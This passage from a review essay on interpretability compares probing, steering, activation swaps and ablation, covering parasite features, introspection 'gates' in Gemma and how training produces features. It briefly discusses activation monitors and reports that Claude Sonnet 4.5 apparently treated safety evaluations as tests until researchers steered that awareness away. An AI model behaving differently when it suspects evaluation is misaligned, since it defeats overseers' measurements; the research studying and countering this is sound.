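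Wang and colleagues report that steering towards joy was 26 times as effective in the middle and later layers as at layer 27. That figure compares steering at four layers, which raised a classifier's probability of joy by 0.55, with steering at layer 27 alone, which raised it by 0.02. Steering at layer 18 alone raised it by 0.15, about seven times as much as at layer 27, but the margins of error for both single-layer results include zero. Layer 27 is the last layer, so there are no later layers to process the change. In MiniCPM-o, steering towards joy at four layers had no clear effect, which leaves some doubt about where that model's peak is.

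Some features can be both read and used to control the output. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe along a single direction is perfectly accurate at layer 5 of Chameleon-7B, and that intervening along the same direction has its largest effect at that layer. But the probe was informative throughout the first 16 layers, so its accuracy would not have shown that intervention has the most effect at layer 5.

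### When separation does predict steering

Two other studies found that steering works better where the activations are more cleanly separated. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested six models on 38 sets of multiple-choice questions about personality, truthfulness and safety. For each set they computed the average difference $\mu$ between activations for the desired and undesired answers, and compared its size with the spread within each group:

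$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\text{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \text{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}.$$

The two terms in the denominator are the total variances of the two groups. They then steered along $\mu$ and measured how quickly the score of the desired answer rose relative to that of the other answer. The correlation between this rate and the SNR was 0.76, and it barely changed when they controlled for the layer or the dataset.

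Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found a similar result on 36 datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering was more reliable when the two groups were better separated along the steering direction and when the differences between individual pairs pointed in similar directions.

These results conflict with the failures less than they seem to, because a probe can separate the groups using any direction, while the SNR concerns only the average difference. In the film-review example, if $n$ has a variance of 9, each group has a total variance of 10 and the SNR is 1/20, or 0.05. A probe still separates the reviews perfectly, but Bhattarai and Alhanai's measure would correctly predict unreliable steering along $\mu$ if the noise makes $\mu$ hard to estimate from a limited sample. In a simulation where they knew the true direction, a high SNR mainly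 indicated that $\mu$ was close to it.

The tasks also differ. Bhattarai and Alhanai compared activations for two answers to the same question, so their direction already relates to what the model might say. Galeone and colleagues compared activations for two kinds of question and hoped that the difference would change the answer. Strengthening the signal that a name is invented will not necessarily make a model refuse if it usually responds to invented names by making something up.

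The studies also measure success differently. A small change in the relative scores of two options counts as steering in the multiple-choice studies, but might not alter a single bet in Walsh and Barkett's study. A correlation of 0.76 also leaves about 42 per cent of the variance unexplained, so there could still be many individual failures.

Galeone and colleagues' direction from the averages, which is the same kind of direction as $\mu$, separated the two groups perfectly but made fabrication worse. They don't report its SNR, so it could be an exception to the correlation or another case that the SNR would have predicted.

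Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared reading and steering most directly. They used a series of directions that runs from a good probe to the average difference $\Delta\mu$:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the groups. For the film reviews, this is proportional to $(1+\lambda, -3)$. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives the perfect probe, and as $\lambda$ grows, the direction turns towards (1, 0). Sadeghi and Becker tested 13 values of $\lambda$, plus the average difference itself, on truthfulness and sentiment in three models. For steering, they compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount, so no direction could win merely by pushing harder.

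The best probes had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the average difference. Yet steering worked best with directions nearer the average difference in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe was only 21 to 64 per cent as effective as steering with the average difference, but for sentiment they were about equally effective.

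In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) used a predictor closer to the output, applying the unembedding matrix directly to an intermediate layer's state and counting how often the right answer already ranked first. Across 24 pairs of categories in five models, the best layer's score had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the effect of steering. For sequences such as the days of the week, this score stayed at zero until layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, although a small nonlinear probe found the answer over 90 per cent of the time by layer 5. Steering had no measurable effect at layer 13 but worked at layer 24.

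In Billa's results, the nonlinear probe reached 100 per cent on geography questions, while the model answered only 60 per cent correctly. The probe may therefore have learned some of the answers in training instead of reading them from the activations. The simpler score avoids this problem because it uses the unembedding matrix, which needs no extra training.

### Why a readable variable may not control the answer

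There are at least four possible reasons, and each calls for a different test.

| The information is | What would establish it | Closest cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unused | Removing every trace of it changes nothing | The expression counter, Gemma's bets |
| Used but outweighed | Increasing it changes the scores, and the answer changes when the rival mechanism is weaker | Evidence that contradicts common sense |
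| Used through another direction | A different direction for the same variable changes the answer | Unfamiliar names, truthfulness |
| Used only in some contexts | The same push works on some inputs and fails on others | The word "green" in a question about boxes |

The evidence is weakest for the claim that a model does not use the information at all, because a push that fails to change the output rules out only one direction at one place in the model. Menon and colleagues' model still produced the right number of expressions, so something in it must have tracked the count, perhaps other features. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found that probes could read many variables in models that solve Sudoku and mazes, but that the probes' directions had no special causal importance. These models, too, may still use the variables in another form.

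Unused information is also hard to distinguish from information that is outweighed. Suppose that recognising an invented name adds 2 to the score of a refusal, while copying the name adds 5 to the score of an answer. Doubling the first contribution gives 4, and the model still answers. A researcher who recorded only the answers would miss the change in the scores and conclude that recognising the name has no effect. Galeone and colleagues think something like this happens in Gemma, where the part of the state unrelated to detection, mostly copying, is about 12 times as large as the detecting part. But copying dominates even more for real names. They also removed the detecting part and found that the predicted word hardly changed, as one would expect if the model didn't use it.

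*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes a more promising candidate, in which a model answers yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. A probe recovered the answer that the evidence supported about 97 per cent of the time, but the model's own answers were right about half the time and often reverted to common sense. The common-sense answer may be overriding the one the evidence supports, but the difference in accuracy would look the same if the evidence had no effect on the model's answers. To distinguish the two, a researcher could weaken the common-sense answer and see whether the model then gives the one the evidence supports.

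There is positive evidence that a model can use information through a different direction from the one used to read it. Sadeghi and Becker improved steering on truthfulness by changing only the direction. Galeone and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 1B refused all the questions about invented things, although its detecting and refusing directions were also nearly at right angles. They conclude that detecting and acting are separate faculties. That goes too far, because Llama answers questions about real things, so some information about which names are real must affect whether it refuses. They acknowledge this and suggest that the information takes a route their directions don't capture.

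A single probe can also mix information the model uses with information it doesn't. Tiwari and colleagues split a truth probe for Gemma 2 9B into SAE features and ranked them in two ways, by closeness to the probe's direction and by how sensitive the model's answer was to each feature. About 12 per cent of the top features appeared in both rankings. Ablating 16 of these shared features flipped the model's answer between true and false on 13 per cent of statements, and ablating 54 flipped it on 27 per cent. Ablating 16 features that only the probe relied on flipped the answer on 6 per cent, and ablating random ones flipped it on 1 per cent. This comparison favours the shared features because the researchers chose them partly for their influence on the answer. When they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the difference shrank to 12 against 8.5 per cent.

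The best evidence for dependence on context comes from Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, who studied 50 concepts in four models. They measured how much a small push $v$ raises the probability of words that express a concept, and showed that the effect is approximately a product of three factors:

$$\sigma_p(Jv)\;\cdot\;\sigma_p(r)\;\cdot\;\text{Corr}_p(r, Jv).$$

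Here $Jv$ is the resulting change in the logits, $r$ is 1 for the concept's words and 0 for all others, and $p$ means that each word is weighted by its current probability. The first factor, capacity, is how much the push changes the logits. The second, responsiveness, is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, where $q$ is the current probability of the concept's words. It is 0.5 when $q$ is one half, but about 0.03 when $q$ is one in a thousand. The last, alignment, is high when the push raises the logits of the concept's words more than those of other words.

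Capacity, responsiveness and alignment all vary with the context. The effect of steering was 84 per cent smaller when capacity was low and 95 per cent smaller when responsiveness was low. When alignment was poor, pushing along a concept's direction could suppress that concept. One prompt said that box A is blue and box B is green, then asked for the colour of box A. Pushing along the direction for "green" at the earlier word "green" raised the probability of the answer "green" 3.2 times as much as pushing at the end of the prompt. One failed experiment therefore can't show that a direction has no effect anywhere. A successful experiment is also limited evidence, because steering may produce the expected output for the wrong reason.

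### Choosing a label for a monitor or for steering

A monitor raises an alarm based on a model's activations, so it needs to read them accurately and can use information that the model doesn't use. Steering needs a direction that changes the output, even if that direction is a mediocre detector. An input label that predicts the feature's activity on new text is therefore more useful for monitoring, while steering calls for an output label that stays accurate when tested by intervention. Arad and colleagues had already shown that the SAE features useful for detection can differ from those useful for steering.

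A monitor also has to be labelled with the right variable. Galeone and colleagues' probe would be excellent for detecting invented names but poor for detecting fabricated answers, because Gemma usually makes something up after such a name and Llama refuses. A probe like Kazei's is more suitable for detecting fabrication because it predicts the response itself.

Choosing labels by purpose fits the approach of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. It now judges its methods by proxy tasks, measurable tasks that stand in for a longer-term safety goal. The team found SAEs good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but linear probes and steering vectors did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect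 or manipulate.

By this standard, researchers need not decide which label gives a feature's true meaning before they use it. But detecting and manipulating a concept should be separate proxy tasks, because a method may do well at one and badly at the other. In Nanda's example of successful manipulation, researchers at Anthropic took the difference between a model's activations when it was told in a prompt that it was in a test and when it was told that it was talking to a real user. Subtracting this difference seemed to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from treating safety evaluations as tests, so that the researchers could measure its behaviour again.

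Some methods try both to detect a concept and to control the output. Shafran and Geva trained probes that could use only directions that the later layers are sensitive to. In the typical case, accuracy at detecting a concept fell from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent, while steering improved by 17 to 118 per cent, depending on the model. Someone who needs the most accurate monitor would still choose the ordinary probe.

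Another option is to use separate directions for reading and steering. Sadeghi and Becker asked three models 4,000 trivia questions and steered them towards saying "I don't know", using the average difference. They compared steering every question with steering only when a probe predicted that the model would not find the right answer, at strengths that lost equally many correct answers. Among wrong answers that the model did not give consistently when asked again, the share that became "I don't know" rose by 29 percentage points with the probe and 25 without it in Llama, 25 and 12 in Qwen, and 17 and 15 in Gemma. Only Qwen passed a stricter test they had set in advance, which required the version with the probe to keep at least 80 per cent of the benefit of steering every question while losing at most half as many correct answers.

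## When an effect on the output does not explain the model's behaviour

Even when a direction steers a model, we can still ask about the feature's effect, role and origin, much as we can about a farming practice. Its effect is what happens when someone steers with it, its role is what it does when nobody intervenes, and its origin is why training produced it. Steering with Arad and colleagues' "primary" feature makes the model repeat "school". The evidence so far suggests that the feature's role is to carry the information that the current word is "primary". Training presumably produced it because this information helped to lower the loss, though nobody seems to have checked.

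Steering measures only a feature's effect, so an output label based on it doesn't explain the feature's origin, which Harris would want from an etic account. Steering may also put the model in a state that it never reaches by itself. In that case, we can learn little from the effect, even about the feature's role.

### Parasite features

Swapping internal states between two runs seemed a better guide to what a model computes with, but the researcher has to know where to make the swap. Researchers often leave this to an algorithm. Distributed Alignment Search, for example, looks for a direction along which swapping changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that such a search can succeed even when the model doesn't use the hypothesised variable.

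This can happen when the model has two unrelated directions. One discriminates between two kinds of text, whether or not the later layers use the difference, and the other steers the output. If the search finds a direction between them, each swap turns part of the difference along the discriminating direction into movement along the steering direction. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

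Their thought experiment starts with a model that correctly chooses "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. They add a neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. With made-up numbers, let the state be $(g, n)$, where $g$ is the new neuron, at −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". The later layers read only $n$, and choose "are" if it is above zero. Both subjects are singular, so "man" gives (−1, −0.5) and "woman" gives (1, −0.5). To swap along a direction $d$ of length 1, the researcher computes

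$$h' = h_{\text{man}} + \left[(h_{\text{woman}} - h_{\text{man}})\cdot d\right]d.$$

The two states differ by (2, 0). The component of this difference along (0.71, 0.71), the direction halfway between gender and number, is about 1.41, so the swap adds (1, 1).

| Direction of the swap | State of "man" after the swap | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| Gender only, (1, 0) | (1, −0.5) | is |
| Number only, (0, 1) | (−1, −0.5) | is |
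| Halfway, (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 0.5) | are |

The halfway swap makes the verb plural. The reverse swap, from "man" into "woman", gives (0, −1.5) and leaves the verb singular. Both results fit the rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, but the model has no connection from gender to the verb until the swap creates one.

This rule is easy to reject, because without any swap the model writes "the woman is". A false account of the mechanism is more likely to mislead when it predicts the right answers. Sutter and colleagues' second case is two-digit addition in Llama-3.1-8B, which gets more than 99 per cent of the sums right. One hypothesis, taken from a benchmark, was that the model might store whether to carry a one. There is a carry in 27 + 64 = 91 but none in 18 + 11 = 29, so swapping a carry variable from the second sum into the first should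 give 81. Earlier searches, which could only rotate the space, had not found such a variable. Sutter and colleagues also let the search stretch and skew a plane within that space, and the swaps then worked.

They examined the plane by moving states around in it and recording the answers. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. When they repeated this for the grammatical number of a subject, which the model does use to choose a verb, the singular and plural states already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. Ablating the plane from the addition model lowered its accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while ablating random planes left it at about 99.1. They could also make the signal that separates carries from non-carries shift answers by amounts other than ten, which a real carry would never do.

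The carry result is less certain than the gender result because a carry does add ten to a sum, whereas gender and verb number are unrelated in English. The case for the carry result therefore depends on the geometry and the ablation. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that other components may compensate for an ablated one. They also prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever there is a steering direction and the two groups of inputs are far enough apart relative to the spread within each group. They expect these conditions to be common, though they have demonstrated parasite features in only a few tasks.

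In a 2024 dispute over a similar problem, Makelov and colleagues described swaps that combined a direction the later layers ignore with one that is normally dormant, and called the results illusions. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so a swap isn't wrong just because it uses one. That is a fair defence of some swaps, but it doesn't apply to the gender neuron, because no later part of the model receives information from it.

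### The circuit behind reports of an injected thought

A direct contribution to an answer can be just as misleading as a successful swap. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) investigates how Gemma3-27B answers Lindsey's question about whether it detects an injected "thought". An obvious guess is that the injection activates features that promote "Yes". For each MLP feature in the layers after the injection, the researchers computed

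$$\text{score} = a\,\left[w\cdot(u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}})\right],$$

where $a$ is the feature's activation, $w$ its writing vector, and $u_{\text{Yes}}$ and $u_{\text{No}}$ the rows of the unembedding matrix for the two answers. A positive score means that the feature directly raises "Yes" relative to "No", so the score works like an output label in the form of a number.

The 200 features with the highest scores had no measurable causal effect on detection. During an injection, resetting them to their activations from a run without one did not meaningfully change how often the model reported an injection. Copying their activations from a run with an injection into a run without one produced almost no reports.

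The features that mattered were among the 200 that most strongly promoted "No". These features are active by default, and an injection suppresses them. "Ablation" here also meant setting a feature back to its activation without an injection, which restores the usual "No". When the researchers ablated progressively more of the top-ranked features, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. In the opposite experiment, copying the features' suppressed activations into ordinary runs made the model report an injection up to 25.1 per cent of the time.

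The researchers call these features gates. A much larger group of earlier features, in the hundreds of thousands, responds to injections and suppresses the gates. Some respond to a particular subject, such as geology, and others to interjections and similar turns of phrase. Ablating all the earlier features connected to the most important gate roughly doubled that gate's activation.

For the features that promote "Yes", the output label is accurate but doesn't help to explain detection. The label "No" is also accurate for the gates, but they contribute to detection by becoming less active. Someone who only turned features up would have found that the gates produce "No", and could easily have concluded that they play no part in detecting an injection.

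### One role with many effects

Ablation is usually better evidence of a feature's role than steering, because it removes something the model was already doing. It can still mislead, because the rest of the system reacts to the removal. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give an example from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts a finch's song, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. The sudden change also disturbs regions downstream, so the effect on the song exaggerates the silenced region's role. In language models, ablation can instead make an attention head's role look smaller than it is, because later components partly compensate for the missing head, by an amount that varies with the input.

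Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, found features that contribute to an answer without being necessary for it. The small model GPT-2 completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the park, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Some SAE features were far more active when a particular name was the right answer. Ablating one of them reduced that name's lead over the wrong one by 0.7 logits, while the average lead was 3.73. After fifteen such features were ablated at once, the model still preferred the right name on 98 per cent of prompts. The most selective features also tended to have the weakest effects.

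A feature can play the same role in every prompt without having a consistent effect on the output. Suppose a prompt contains a string of random words followed by "enlarged", and later repeats the string. The model should then write "enlarged". A feature that helps with copying will promote "enlarged" here and some other word in the next prompt. If a researcher averages the changes in output over many prompts, as TokenChange does, the average will be spread too thinly over the vocabulary to give the feature an output label.

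Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, looked for this pattern in Gemma-2-2B. They ablated each feature in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the logits. In all three types of SAE they tried, few features changed the logits in the same direction every time. They distinguished "value-like" features, connected with stored facts such as which country a city is in, from "pointer-like" features, connected with operations such as copying or applying a rule from the prompt. The effects of pointer-like features were mostly scattered. Those of value-like features were more orderly, but usually still covered several directions. The comparison is uneven because each task yielded between 4 and 78 pointer-like features per SAE, while they analysed over a thousand value-like features per SAE. All the SAEs also came from one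 layer of one model.

Context also matters for directions that don't come from SAEs. Shafran and Geva, who split a push's effect into capacity, responsiveness and alignment, computed the direction that would best promote a given concept in each context. In most of their models, the best directions for the same concept in two contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. A direction computed in one context and used in another had at most 40 per cent of the alignment of the best direction there, and less than 10 per cent in early layers.

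Much of what a steered model writes was already likely before steering. At strengths that kept the text fluent, about 94.5 per cent of the added probability went to tokens that had ranked in the top 2.5 per cent without steering. Steering in random directions showed the same pattern. So when steering produces a sensible word, the prompt is part of the cause, and an output label that omits the prompt is incomplete.

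### Why training produced a feature

To explain a feature's origin in Harris's way, a researcher needs to identify a process that created or preserved the feature because of some benefit. Training looks like such a process, because stochastic gradient descent changes the network's weights in many small steps, each meant to lower the loss. In an interview with Quanta Magazine (2025), the researcher Naomi Saphra adapted a famous remark about evolution: "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent." The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* argues that researchers have difficulty telling a pleasing story from a useful analysis if they don't study how a system developed.

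*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* proposes that the function of a set of weights is its role in minimising the loss. If so, researchers are better placed to study functions than Harris was, because they can retrain a small network with one thing changed, whereas he could not rerun centuries of Indian famines without a ban on cow slaughter. They need to do something like this because experiments on the finished network cannot establish function in this sense. As *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out, ablating a neuron shows only what happens when it is removed from a network that was trained with it present. It doesn't show that the network needed to learn what the neuron does.

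Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trace features back to the loss most directly. They ask why models that learn only to predict the next token also compute things that don't help to predict it. For a feature at one layer and one position in the text, they split the gradient, the signal that tells training how to change the weights $\theta$, into three parts:

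$$\nabla_\theta L = \nabla_\theta L_{\text{direct}} + \nabla_\theta L_{\text{pre-cached}} + \nabla_\theta L_{\text{shared}}.$$

The direct part comes from the feature's use in predicting the next token. The pre-cached part comes from its use at later positions, which can read it through attention. The shared part can shape the feature without passing through it, because the network uses the same weights at every position and a skill learned for one position also appears at others.

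The researchers trained a small model on Othello games, then repeated the training with the same data in the same order. At each step of the repeat, they calculated how far each part of the gradient moved a feature towards its final form. Only some squares on the board affect which moves are legal next. The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for each part's total contribution. A positive number means that the part helped to build the representation of the square.

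| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

The model represents the irrelevant squares, though less accurately. The direct part of the gradient doesn't explain why it represents them, since its contribution there is indistinguishable from zero. These features come mostly from weights shared across positions, and partly from their use in later moves. A researcher who looked only at what such a feature does for the next move would find no effect and might think the feature had no explanation. The shared part shows that a feature can be a by-product, present at one position because the same weights were useful at another. In that case the weights lowered the loss, but the feature at that position did not.

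In a second experiment, on children's stories, Rofin and colleagues blocked the pre-cached part during training. The loss rose from 2.53 to 3.29, but probes could still identify parts of speech about as well as before, so the use of those features at later positions contributed little to their development. The full method requires retraining a model from scratch, which is impractical for a large one. For Gemma 2, they instead compared how ablating a feature affected the next token and later ones. This gives an estimate that applies near the finished model, not along the path that training took, so for large models the method relies on a feature's present effects.

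Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, ask which training texts produced a component. Their main example is the induction head, an attention head that detects a repeating sequence such as "A B … A" and makes "B" more likely to come next. They estimated how much each text contributed to such heads in models with 14 to 160 million parameters, then retrained the models. Removing the influential texts, at most 10 per cent of the data, made the heads appear later, and repeating those texts made them appear sooner. Removing or repeating random texts had little effect. Many of the influential texts were repetitive, such as LaTeX and XML code.

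Harris could not run this kind of experiment on causes. But the heads eventually reached similar strength with or without the chosen texts, so the texts affected how quickly the heads formed, not whether they formed. Chen and colleagues suggest that induction heads lower the loss on a broad range of text. They give only preliminary examples for SAE features.

Other work records when features form. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, match features across several stages of training and estimate when each becomes causally important for a task. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measure when the loss is especially sensitive to the directions that encode a concept. If a concept occupies $k$ of $d$ dimensions and a share $\pi$ of the squared gradient lies within them, they calculate

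$$\text{engagement} = \log_2\frac{\pi}{k/d},$$

and subtract the same quantity for a control with random labels. For instance, a concept with 10 of 1,000 dimensions would have 1 per cent of the gradient by chance. If it has 4 per cent and the control has 2, the result is 2 − 1 = 1.

For 11 of 12 concepts in one model and 9 of 12 in the other, this measure first peaked before the steepest improvement in a probe's accuracy. The point at which half the measure's total had accumulated came before that improvement for only 4 of 12 concepts in each model. The researchers warn that the measure is not evidence that a model uses a concept, and it doesn't show how much a concept reduced the loss.

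The role of the gates in Gemma is fairly clear, but much about them remains unexplained. Their characteristic response to injections is much weaker before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, the ability to tell injections from ordinary runs first appeared after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Training on the preferred answers alone did not produce it, and removing any one subject area from the pairs made little difference. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* therefore identifies a kind of training that produces the ability, but does not explain what the gates did to lower the loss during that training.

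The evidence on origins is limited, and the best of it concerns small models and attention heads. No published study appears to follow an individual SAE feature in a large language model through training and measure how much it reduced the loss. Explanations of such features in Harris's sense are mostly conjectures, as was his account of the cattle taboo's origin.

### What a causal claim needs in order to generalise

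Most published claims about features concern effects and roles, and these too can go further than the evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the philosopher and computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions to a model that refuses harmful requests. They ask whether certain activations go together with refusal, whether changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, and whether a different activation would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it answered. A probe can test only for the association. Steering and ablation measure the average effect of a change over the prompts tested. None of these methods shows that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that it will work against a new kind of attack.

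They ask researchers to state exactly what quantity they are estimating, which changes to the model are allowed, and which rival explanations the results cannot distinguish. A claim that a result will hold under new conditions needs its own justification. A modest claim about the "primary" feature would be that setting it to a certain strength raises the probability of "school" in a given set of prompts. This claim leaves open whether the feature is about education.

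Munigety's experiments show why a result may not hold on other prompts. The main attention head that moves the right name into place kept nearly all its effect when the sentences were reworded. On changed prompts, the name features often remained active for the right names, but their causal effects became much weaker. A monitor based on these features might therefore still work on the changed prompts even if steering with them failed. Researchers usually test an input label by checking that the feature is active on new text, but this check would not reveal the weaker causal effects.

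Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation that a component supposedly performs, then predicting what an intervention should change, where and when the change should occur, and what should stay the same. Parasite features show why it matters to predict what should stay the same. Swapping a real carry variable should change the tens digit by one, and removing it should make addition less accurate. The plane in Llama met the first condition but barely met the second.

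Interventions are still stronger evidence than correlation. If an activation predicts refusal, it may cause the refusal, or some earlier state may cause both. More observations of the same kind may not settle which, but changing the activation can. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though only one is magnetised. An observer needs a magnet to tell them apart.

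Sutter and colleagues don't reject swaps either. They hold that matching a hypothesis under intervention is necessary for a faithful feature, but not sufficient. They used further interventions to expose their parasite features, and ablation ruled out the features promoting "Yes". Many explanations are consistent with a single successful push, and more swaps and ablations can eliminate some of them if the explanations imply different results.
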